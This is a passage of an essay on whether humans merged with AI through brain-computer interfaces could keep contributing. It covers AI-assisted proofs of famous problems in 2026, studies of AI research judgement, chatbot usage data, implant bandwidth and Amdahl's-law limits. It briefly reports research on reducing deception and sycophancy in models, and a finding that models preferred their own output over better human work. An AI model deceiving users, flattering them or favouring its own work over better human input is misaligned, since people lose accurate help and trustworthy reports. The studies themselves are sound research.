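| Elliptic curve records, from August | Mathematicians | A technique that Noam Elkies of Harvard introduced in 2006 | People running AI-aided searches |
| Navier–Stokes, September | OpenAI staff | AI agents, building on two mathematicians' strategy | About 10,000 AI agents |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic | Alpöge, then increasingly Anthropic's model Claude | Mostly Claude |
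| Invariant subspace problem, December | Open for decades | An unreleased Claude model | The same model |

Choosing the problem took little skill in these cases because the problems were already famous. OpenAI's staff tried every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, and a program could have worked from the same list. Recognising a good question that nobody has written down yet is harder, and results on famous problems can't show whether AI can do it.

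### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over its origin

Two AI-assisted teams working on the Navier–Stokes prize problem relied heavily on an unusual strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed within a finite time. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa built an endless series of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combined them into one that "blows up". But the combination required an outside force too irregular to satisfy the terms of the prize. The two teams worked out how to make the force smooth.

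One team was OpenAI's. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company describes what its staff did:

- They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, including versions that asked for opposite answers.
- They set easier problems alongside the main ones. About 100 agents solved one of these, on the Euler equations for fluids without friction, in roughly 50 hours.
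- They then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
- They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

The group that solved the problem had received this guidance and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model needed 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean. The staff's decisions resemble those of a research manager, and simple rules could reproduce most of them: try every version, put more effort where something is working, and share what the groups find. Software already did some of the sharing. OpenAI did not report a run without this guidance, so its importance is unknown.

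The other team consisted of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge, who had worked on related problems for most of a year with models from several companies. OpenAI acknowledges that it began its work after hearing rumors that turned out to be about the pair. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted the pair's method after learning of their progress. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that the pair's work had influenced the proof. He said that the agents had solved the Euler problem by completely different means, although their Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

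If the pair's drafts did reach the model through training, people supplied more of the approach than OpenAI's account suggests. Even a rumor can help a company by suggesting that a problem may now be solvable. Buckmaster also says that OpenAI first told him the model was given only the problem statement, and that he learned later in the same conversation that a whole team had been involved. Short descriptions of an "autonomous" result can omit a good deal of human work.

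The two teams' work was close to a contest between a human-AI partnership and AI working with light supervision. The partnership got the first result on the Euler equations with an outside force, and OpenAI's agents got the first on Navier–Stokes. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. We can't tell from this record which arrangement is better, because OpenAI used an internal model well ahead of its public ones and, by Bubeck's estimate, several million dollars' worth of computing. The November result also came more than two months after OpenAI's, in a year when models were improving quickly.

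### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. Alpöge released his proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, and the next day independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had accepted it.

In his announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he had been trying to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

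He gives an example. Mathematicians long ago proved an easier relative of the hypothesis with an argument that depends on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function equals zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude were considering a chain of operations called theta lifts, each imitating some multiplicity, and had to decide how long to make it. Claude suggested using √*X* links for an argument about the primes up to *X*, or a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge thinks this will make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He says he has little mastery of the branch of mathematics the argument ended up in.

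Commentators drew opposite conclusions from the proof. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found it alone and needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. Marcus is right that Alpöge did far more than type in the question, but one success can't show whether his guidance was necessary. Someone would have to run the same model on the problem many times without him to find out.

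An earlier result suggests that some human input is easy to replace. In August an unreleased version of Claude made progress on a related problem about the Riemann zeta function, the function at the centre of the hypothesis. Anthropic reports that the person running the attempt mostly sent encouragement, like "keep going" and "believe in yourself". These messages, which a few lines of code could send, seem to have kept the model working after it doubted it could make meaningful progress. Claude then used other copies of itself to look for counterexamples, search 54 papers for earlier versions of the result and prove it again from scratch. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined the work afterwards.

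### Old ideas and new ones

AI has looked less impressive in the search for elliptic curves of high rank, which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* presents as evidence of AI's current limits. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Its rank is roughly the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude beat the record in days, after mathematicians had spent years on the search.

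Progress then slowed. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist and one of the leading searchers, estimates that he and others have gone through about 10 billion billion curves. They have found three of rank at least 32, two with Elkies's help. All the new curves come from his 2006 technique of slicing a particular geometric surface. Li has found several other surfaces that work about as well, but nobody knows how to produce ever higher ranks. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the three curves, sees no sign that any person or computer has such a method. AI has reached a limit here, and its human partners have not got past it either.

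Elkies, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa gave AI important ideas to work with, but those ideas were already in print, so an autonomous AI can use them as easily as a merged person can. Merged people would gain an advantage only if they kept adding new ideas, as Alpöge did.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

People had the smallest visible role in the invariant subspace problem. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation with complex numbers maps at least one line into itself. The open question was whether something similar is always true in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles still make sense. On December 2, Anthropic released a counterexample and credited it to an internal Claude model. Anthropic's researchers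 confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

A proof checker can establish that a proof is valid, but people still have to make sure that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how to do this. The auditors traced the terms in the statement back to their basic definitions. They confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces and not the wider class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians had found counterexamples in the 1980s. They also removed the condition that the subspace must be closed (contain all its limit points). The proof then failed, as it should, because no counterexample exists without that condition.

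This work will remain as long as people ask the questions, because somebody has to know what they meant by them. But it is a small part of the total work, and an outsider can do it after the AI has finished. People's earlier results on the problem were mixed. Two preprints from 2023 claimed to prove the opposite answer, and the counterexample contradicts both.

Mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". It also describes a lecture in which Terence Tao urged colleagues to put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on explaining and refining proofs. Explaining and refining proofs could give mathematicians plenty to do, but it would help a merged mathematician compete only if a better understanding of today's proofs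 led to results that AI would not otherwise reach.

### The attempts nobody announces

Companies publicise successful proofs and rarely describe the runs that produced nothing, so these cases show what AI can do but not how often it succeeds. OpenAI has given some information about its other runs. Its agents produced about 300 billion tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) across all the problems in its September effort, and about 130 billion of these went into Navier–Stokes. Some of the remaining output led to the Euler result, but OpenAI's announcement mentions no further solutions. Staff cut the other attempts short to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, so they weren't necessarily failures.

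In October OpenAI released 706 results at once. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many problems the company tried.

The same bias affects what we know about human-AI teams. Buckmaster described most of the pair's year as slow going, and few people would have heard about it if the work had led nowhere. If many other well-guided projects failed, the 2026 results could make human guidance look more useful than it is. They could also make autonomous AI look more reliable than it is. To compare the two, researchers would need to choose the problems in advance and report every attempt.

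### Research without a proof checker

Most research has no tool that can check results the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. Studies of AI safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, separate work that can be clearly scored from work that depends on judgement.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is strong evidence that AI can find its own approach outside mathematics. But someone had already decided what counted as a failure and how to measure it, so the agents could try something, look at the score and try again.

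AI does worse when it has to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of safety proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it may have done little better than guessing. The gap between the model's score and the human estimate is less likely to be due to chance.

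This weakness may not be temporary, because newer models haven't clearly narrowed the gap. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with three of them. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored slightly below it. That score doesn't mean much by itself, since a model that was really right 55 percent of the time would score below half on about one run in seven. But none of the three improved the way models did in mathematics over the same period.

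This is the best evidence so far that a researcher's judgement adds something AI lacks. It also fits the experiments, where teams did best when the person was the stronger partner. However, the labels are experts' opinions about proposals, and experts may share tastes that have little to do with which projects would work, so a model that disagreed with them could occasionally be right.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar weakness when it tested six recent models on its own work. Staff graded the results by hand, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 82 percent, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing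 ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a bias that would make a system a poor judge of when to hand a decision to a person.

Some of people's advantage may disappear quickly. Two Claude models already matched a contractor at analysing a data center, and a 17-point gap between two leading models suggests that the score depends on how a company trains its AI as well as on some general limit. Epoch's employees also set the standard themselves and know what their organisation wants, which an AI has to be told.

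### Software and everyday work

Early evidence from programming suggested that experts worked faster without AI. In a 2025 trial by METR, a group that tests AI systems, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

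That result is now out of date. In a follow-up that METR published in February 2026, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, although the margin of error included no effect. METR considered this estimate unreliable because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. Both trials compared developers working with and without AI, so they don't show what a developer adds to a coding agent. The developers' mistaken estimates in 2025 of how AI affected their speed are still relevant to merger, because merged people might be just as wrong about whether the combination was working.

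Records of everyday use show how involved people remain. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai website from two weeks in April and May 2026. In 72 percent, the person led and the AI assisted. The AI did the work with little or no human involvement in 18.2 percent. That share was much higher for routine products:

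| Task | Share in which the AI worked largely alone |
|---|---|
| Making presentation slides | 58.7% |
| Converting document formats | 53.3% |
| Making spreadsheets | 42.9% |
| All conversations | 18.2% |

People were more involved when mistakes would have serious consequences. Conversations about high-stakes work lasted 12.4 turns on average, compared with 6.5 for trivial tasks, and users were less likely to accept the answer unchanged (13 percent versus 21 percent). About half of all conversations involved friction, such as a misunderstanding, and users tried to fix it in 78.7 percent of those.

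These figures measure how much people were involved, not whether they improved the result. A user who rewrites a good answer may make it worse, as the radiologists did when they overruled a stronger AI. Much of the human contribution was also explaining what the user wanted. Most people began with a vague goal and asked for the whole product at once, then gave more precise instructions as the stakes rose. This context is useful to any AI, but a customer can provide it without being part of the system that does the work.

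The sample also leaves out the most autonomous work, because it covers Anthropic's chatbot but not Claude Code or Claude Cowork, the company's products for handing longer tasks to an agent. People who choose a chatbot have already chosen to stay involved. In addition, an AI model sorted the conversations. Shao and colleagues checked each category against human labels for ten conversations, found 56 percent agreement, and revised the instructions until the model matched all the labels. They don't describe a similar check on new conversations, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large differences between tasks.

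### Which contributions are likely to last

The human share of the mathematical work shrank faster than almost anyone expected. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stated that neither people nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof came three months later. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050. Williams also notes that expert forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Given this record, AI's failure to choose an approach today is not enough to support claims that it will never be able to.

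Finding an approach therefore looks like something people will contribute only until AI catches up, wherever a computer can score the attempts. Similarly, chess players noticed engines' misjudgements until the engines stopped making them. Alpöge's guidance may have been essential in November, but the next model could need less of it, and the record of his work with Claude shows how to give such guidance.

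People's judgement of unfinished ideas may stay useful for longer. It can take years to learn whether a research proposal was good, so developers have few clear results to train AI on. People in the AgentDS competition used this kind of judgement when they rejected a model because they distrusted its high test score. But slow feedback also makes this judgement hard for people to learn, and AI could run many small projects to find out which proposals work. A merged researcher would have an advantage as long as asking an expert cost less than running those projects.

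People can keep contributing context for as long as they have information that AI can't get. Some of that information is easy to transfer. Epoch's staff, for example, could write down their house standards in more detail. People's wishes are harder to transfer, because people can change their minds and no earlier record will show it. Their choice of goals also comes from these wishes. But a merged person doesn't have to take part in the work to express a wish or choose a goal. An owner can set a goal, leave an autonomous AI to pursue it and come back to look at the result.

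Even a small human contribution could matter a great deal if everything else had to wait for it, and economists study such cases as bottlenecks. A faster way to send instructions to the machine would probably have helped little in the cases here, because the instructions were short. OpenAI's staff steered thousands of agents with prompts, and Alpöge could type his suggestions to Claude, although he had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. People have more difficulty understanding what AI produces. A version of the Riemann proof written out for people runs to 250,000 pages, and delivering them to the brain in a second would not make anyone understand them.

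## Physical measurements: how much a brain-computer interface could add

Supporters of merger could accept all of these results and attribute them to the interface. The chess centaurs and the doctors in the trials read the machine's output from a screen and answered by typing, clicking or talking, so a person with a direct link to the AI might do better. Musk has given this as the reason for building Neuralink. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying in 2018, "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow."

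He is right only if people think faster than they type and talk. If the speeds are roughly the same, a faster link would have little more to transmit. Engineers have measured how fast BCIs transmit information, and psychologists have measured how fast people take it in and act on it, so we can compare the two.

### What an implant records

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, which an electrode in the brain can pick up from nearby neurons. In Neuralink's device, which Silverman describes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, a robot inserts flexible threads lined with electrodes into the brain, and the threads connect to an implant in the skull. Most such devices for movement and typing record from the motor cortex, where activity changes with the movement a person attempts, even if the person is paralyzed.

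Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 percent of the brain. Aleph sells a rival method, but it fairly points out that a small sample is enough to steer a cursor, whereas thoughts involve activity all over the brain.

A program called a decoder then works out what the person is trying to do. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) tested a decoder for typing with two paralysed people. Mass General Brigham's *brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* explains the steps:

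1. A screen shows an ordinary keyboard, with each letter assigned to one finger and one movement (up, down or curled).
2. The person tries to make the movement for the letter they want.
3. The decoder matches the brain activity to a letter.
4. A language model corrects the result by checking which words are likely to follow one another.

The decoder worked well after participants had typed as few as 30 practice sentences. It only had to decode the finger movements they attempted, not their thoughts, so it would convey a person's doubts about an AI's answer only if the person typed them.

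A device that reads more of a person's thoughts also gives them more to confirm, as Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. A word can be active in the brain because someone is about to say it, but also because they are reading it, holding it back or weighing it against other words. Recent systems can reconstruct some of the meaning of language that people hear or imagine, but the person still has to pick out what they want to say.

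Devices outside the skull avoid surgery but get a weaker and blurrier signal. This is the main trade-off for electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, according to *EEG-based brain-computer interface enables real-time robotic hand control at individual finger level*.

### The fastest links so far

Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing correctly among 1,000 targets conveys about 10 bits. The standard formula, which *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* uses, also subtracts something for mistakes. With *N* targets, a probability *P* of choosing the right one, and *T* seconds per choice, the rate is

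(1/*T*) × [log₂*N* + *P* log₂*P* + (1 − *P*) log₂((1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1))]

A person who chooses among 10 targets every four seconds without a mistake transmits 0.83 bits per second. At 90 percent accuracy, the rate falls to 0.63.

The best recent cursor figures come from Neuralink. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several participants have exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second that Neuralink gives for people using a mouse. One of them, Nick, passed 10 bits per second within his first week. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested a device that needs no surgery and found it more than ten times slower than a mouse.

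| Task | Link | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Neuralink implant (company figure) | Over 10 bits per second |
| Cursor | Mouse (company figure) | 8 to 10 bits per second |
| Cursor | Mouse in the Brainfingers study | 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second |
| Cursor | Brainfingers | 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second |
| Typing | Neuralink implant (company figure) | 40 words per minute |
| Typing | Implant in the 2026 typing study | 22 words per minute |
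| Typing | Advanced typist using their hands | 120 words per minute |
| Speech | Implant in a 2023 study | 62 words per minute |
| Speech | Recommended pace for a narrator | 160 words per minute |

The two cursor tests aren't directly comparable, since mouse scores were much lower in one than in the other. But in Neuralink's own comparison, its best users perform about as well as people using a mouse. That is an enormous gain for someone who can't move their hands, but it would not have helped the chess players or most of the doctors, because they already had a mouse.

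Typing with an implant is still much slower than typing by hand. In Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, Chang, who has worked on a different BCI that decodes speech, describes an implant that types 22 words per minute as "among the fastest motor-cortex typing BCIs yet". Neuralink aims to reach 140 words per minute in its speech trial, which is about the speed of ordinary conversation. Able-bodied people can already talk to an AI at that speed.

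### Neuralink and its rivals

In late November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to start LINK, the first pivotal trial of an implanted BCI in the United States (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A pivotal trial is a late-stage test that a company uses to seek permission to sell a device. More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's studies so far. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible for this trial. Silverman notes that the company hasn't announced how many people will take part or when the trial will end, and that success wouldn't guarantee approval.

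Several rivals want to avoid surgery:

- **Aleph** sends ultrasound through the skull to map blood flow, which rises where neurons are active. In June 2026 it published what it believes is the most detailed image yet of the blood vessels in a living human brain. This shows that it can see through the skull, not yet that it can decode thoughts.
- **Bridge Neurotech** also uses ultrasound and raised $13.5 million in October, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*.
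- **Subsense** is developing a system based on nanoparticles that people would inhale through the nose. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Kurzweil has become an adviser.

Merge Labs, Altman's company, is still doing early research. Ultrasound could show more of the brain than electrodes do, but with a delay, because it measures blood flow, which changes a second or more after neurons fire.

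### When an AI copilot helps with the steering

Software that assists the user can also make a BCI faster. In *Brain–Computer Interface Control With Artificial Intelligence Copilots* (2025), Jonathan Kao and colleagues at UCLA had people control a cursor and a robotic arm through EEG with help from an AI copilot. With the copilot, a participant with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate. He could also use the arm to move blocks to chosen places, which he couldn't do without the copilot.

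If the participant hit 39 targets in the time he previously took to hit 10, then 29 of the 39, or about three quarters, depended on the AI copilot. This fraction is a rough measure of the AI's contribution, not its share of the steering. In the block task, the person would have achieved nothing without the copilot.

The brain signals were no richer than before, so the improvement came from needing less information from the person. Zheng and Meister recommend taking this further, arguing that a robot that predicts its user's likely requests would need only a few spoken words, such as "Siri: sip beer", and no implant. The person would still be necessary because only he knows whether he wants a beer, not because he moves the arm better than a machine.

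Matt Angle, who works at the implant company Paradromics, objects to this approach. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he accepts AI copilots as a temporary solution but says that they come "at the cost of agency", since people want to control their own actions. This is a good reason to build better implants for paralysed people. It is also a problem for merger, because a merged person who gains speed by letting the AI do more has less control over their actions.

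### How fast people think

Zheng and Meister put the information throughput of human behavior at about 10 bits per second. They calculate it by asking how many different things a person could have done in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. An advanced typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute types two words, or about ten characters, each second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information on average. So the rate is

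2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Meister puts it another way in an interview with The Transmitter, saying that the typist could produce about 1,000 (roughly 2¹⁰) different strings of letters in the next second. Typists depend on the predictability of ordinary text and slow down sharply when they have to type random characters.

Slow fingers could explain the typist's result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at people who absorb information first and use it later. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. Dividing the bits of information in the scramble by the study time gives a speed of perception that isn't limited by the hands.

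| What the person memorised | Possibilities | Time spent studying | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scrambled Rubik's cube | 2⁶⁵ | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| A shuffled deck of cards | 2²²⁶ | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| 1,467 binary digits | 2¹⁴⁶⁷ | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

These record or near-record performances were all within about a factor of two of the typist's rate. If the hands were the main limit, people who only had to look and remember should have been much faster.

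By the same calculation, the typing implant at 110 characters per minute carries 1.8 bits per second, and the speech implant about 5. Both are still slower than their users' minds, so improving them will help. But Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through any interface, so a telephone would serve him just as well. They call the belief that the mind is much faster than the mouth "the Musk illusion". At any moment a person could think or do any of about a thousand things, which makes it feel as if they could do them all at once.

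### Objections to the estimate

The figure of 10 bits per second is a rounded summary of a wide range. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 bits per second for simple reaction tests to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It gives 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech in 17 languages, but only 13 for listening to English. The speech and listening figures differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how well a listener can predict the next sound. A better summary would be "tens of bits per second at most", which is still far short of what Musk hopes for.

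A stronger objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of a person's information, according to a summary of their published comment in Xie and Alanwar's *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). Angle calculates, for example, that describing the posture of 14 groups of joints, with ten positions each, ten times a second takes about 465 bits per second. Sauerbrei still called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

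This matters more for a merged dancer or surgeon than for a merged mathematician. A direct link to the motor system might let someone control a complicated robot body with great skill, and the 10-bit estimate doesn't rule that out. But the contributions that looked most useful in chess, medicine and research were noticing mistakes, suggesting approaches and rejecting plans. These are deliberate activities, which the limit does cover.

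Angle also points out that high-resolution recording can still be necessary even though thinking is slow. A speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a license plate, even though the plate number takes up only a few bytes. Similarly, thousands of electrodes may be worth having because they make it easier to find the 10 bits among the brain's other activity, although they don't increase the number of bits to find.

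Jiang raises the most important doubt, which is that all these rates come from people acting through an ordinary body, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain that never reaches the hands or voice. Nobody has measured such a stream. Jiang thinks it unlikely to be many times faster, because brains evolved to control bodies and work at a body's pace. The memory contests support this view, though contestants also had to move to show what they had learned. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit, but added that nobody knows why it exists. Until someone explains it, we can't be sure it is permanent.

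### An hour of output

At 10 bits per second, a person produces 4.5 kilobytes an hour. For a rough comparison, the approximately 10,000 agents in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem produced about 130 billion tokens in about 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, they averaged about 148,000 tokens an hour each. At four characters per token, a common rule of thumb, that is about 590 kilobytes of text, or about 130 times the person's output.

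But that comparison understates the person's relative output. The 4.5-kilobyte figure leaves out everything predictable in the typist's text, while the 590-kilobyte figure is for ordinary text. At 120 words per minute, the typist produces 36,000 characters an hour, or 36 kilobytes of ordinary text. By that measure, a single agent produced about 16 times as much as the typist.

Even 16 may be too high, because Zheng and Meister count only choices that affect the outcome, and much of the agents' text must have gone into dead ends, checks and duplicated work. But people type from a manuscript much faster than they compose something worth writing, so the person's useful output is also lower than 4.5 kilobytes. Nobody has a good way to measure useful content for either side.

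The number of agents makes the bigger difference. OpenAI could run 10,000 agents at once, and together they produced about 160,000 times as much text as one typist. Even if only 1 percent of their text was useful and all of the typist's was, the agents would still produce 1,600 times as much useful text. A merged person could command as many agents, but could read only a tiny part of what they wrote.

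A person's few bits can still be valuable. Rejecting a bad plan takes one bit and could save a year of work, and Edwards's bishop sacrifice took only a few clicks. The main drawback of including a person is the time the AI spends waiting for them.

### How much a person slows the work down

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and a person spends 5 of those hours reading, thinking and answering while everything else waits. AI then speeds up the other 95 hours. If *p* is the share of the original time that must still pass through the person at human speed, and the rest runs *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

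1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. However large *k* becomes, the result can't exceed 1/*p*, which is 20 when *p* is 5 percent.

| Speed of the AI's part | Time for the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 14.5 hours | 6.9 |
| 100 times faster | 5.95 hours | 16.8 |
| 1,000 times faster | 5.1 hours | 19.6 |
| No time at all | 5 hours | 20 |

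An autonomous AI that could also do the person's part 1,000 times faster would finish in six minutes.

The calculation also depends on how much of the person's time goes on communicating with the computer rather than thinking. If one of the five hours goes on typing and clicking and the other four on understanding the problem and deciding what to do, a perfect BCI would save the one hour and raise the limit from 20 to 25. To go much further, the person would have to think faster or leave more of the decisions to the AI, and adding electrodes does neither. Replacing parts of the brain with faster hardware or copying a whole brain into software might speed up thought, but it's unclear whether the result would still be the same person.

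The limit applies only to work that has to wait for a person. If an AI can work on other projects while someone considers an answer, the delay holds up one project but may barely reduce total output. A customer may also prefer a correct answer in five hours to a worse one in six minutes. The limit is most serious where speed decides who wins, as in financial trading or cyberattacks, and where *p* is large because people insist on checking everything.

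### Writing into the brain

A brain-computer interface that only reads the brain can't improve a person's judgement. To do that, it would have to send signals into the brain, and devices that do this are much less advanced.

Stimulation already has medical uses. Jiang mentions implants that respond to abnormal brain activity in epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, and an experiment in which stimulation gave a person a sense of touch and improved their control of a robotic arm. Vision has been harder to restore. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that, after decades of work, people with electrodes implanted in the retina had all remained legally blind. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists a human trial of a vision implant as upcoming and an implant in a blind cat as a milestone. These devices change how the brain works or provide simple sensations, but none conveys a fact or the reasons behind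 an AI's diagnosis.

People can already get facts into their brains quickly. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that screens deliver information from the internet in a form the visual system handles very well. To do better, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to the person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from understanding how the brain stores either.

Transferring skills is also difficult. Jiang gives the example of a pianist, whose ability depends on the shape of her hands, her muscle control and years of correcting mistakes by ear. Copying her brain activity into someone with different hands wouldn't give them her ability, though stimulation might help them learn faster. Jiang leaves open whether a device could someday write facts and abstract ideas directly, which is the case that matters most for a merged researcher or manager.

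Writing into the brain could also do damage. MIT Media Lab's *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* used a language model in place of a human brain and a second program to alter the model's internal activity during tasks. Changes that suited the task improved performance, but unsuitable changes reduced it by more. A language model is a poor substitute for a brain, so the size of the effect means little for people. This work is at an early stage, and the project describes real tests as infeasible for now.

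### Which technology arrives first

Future interfaces may overcome many of these limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book behind If Anyone Builds It, accept this but think it will happen too late. They compare merged humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, when the Model T appeared. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but engineers would build the racing car first, even if others had started on the horse up to twenty years before the first mass-market car. It's easier to build a fast machine from scratch than to rebuild an animal that evolved for something else.

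The last ten years fit their argument. When Neuralink started in 2016, AlphaGo could still lose a game to a human champion. Neuralink put its first implant in a person in 2024 and now has permission for a pivotal trial. Its best users control a computer about as well as people using a mouse. In the same period, AI went from playing board games to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The comparison is imperfect because a merged person might be more like the driver than the horse. The car replaced the horse, whose only job was to pull, but the driver kept his job because the Model T couldn't steer itself. An autonomous AI by definition needs no one to steer it, so this supports the case for merger only until AI becomes autonomous.

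AI could also speed up neurotechnology, whereas cars did nothing to improve horses. It could design better decoders, find new materials and analyse far more recordings than people can. Decoders already use language models to correct their output. But the law that limits a merged person also limits this research. If half the time needed to develop an implant is spent waiting to see how animals and patients respond, AI can at most double the pace. Any AI that dramatically sped up brain research could also speed up AI research, which doesn't require waiting for patients to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a partial understanding of how the brain stores knowledge might help AI developers before it helped anyone build an implant.

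Another reply is to slow AI down until people catch up. Yudkowsky and Soares favour this themselves, and Bashkansky's hopeful picture of 2035 depends on it. This would work if limits on AI lasted until the neurotechnology was ready, which could take decades at the present rate, and if no country or company broke them. But a society that could enforce such limits would already have a way to control AI, with or without implants.

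## Economic and evolutionary models: whether competition removes people

Employers look at costs as well as results, so how much a person adds to an AI's work does not alone determine whether they keep the job. A merged worker needs food, housing, sleep, years of education and brain surgery, while an autonomous AI needs none of these. Economists have modelled what happens to wages when machines can do most work, and other researchers argue that competition between firms and between states will push people out of decision-making. None of them modelled merged workers, but their reasoning also applies to such workers.

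### One firm's choice

A firm gains by keeping a person in a process only if

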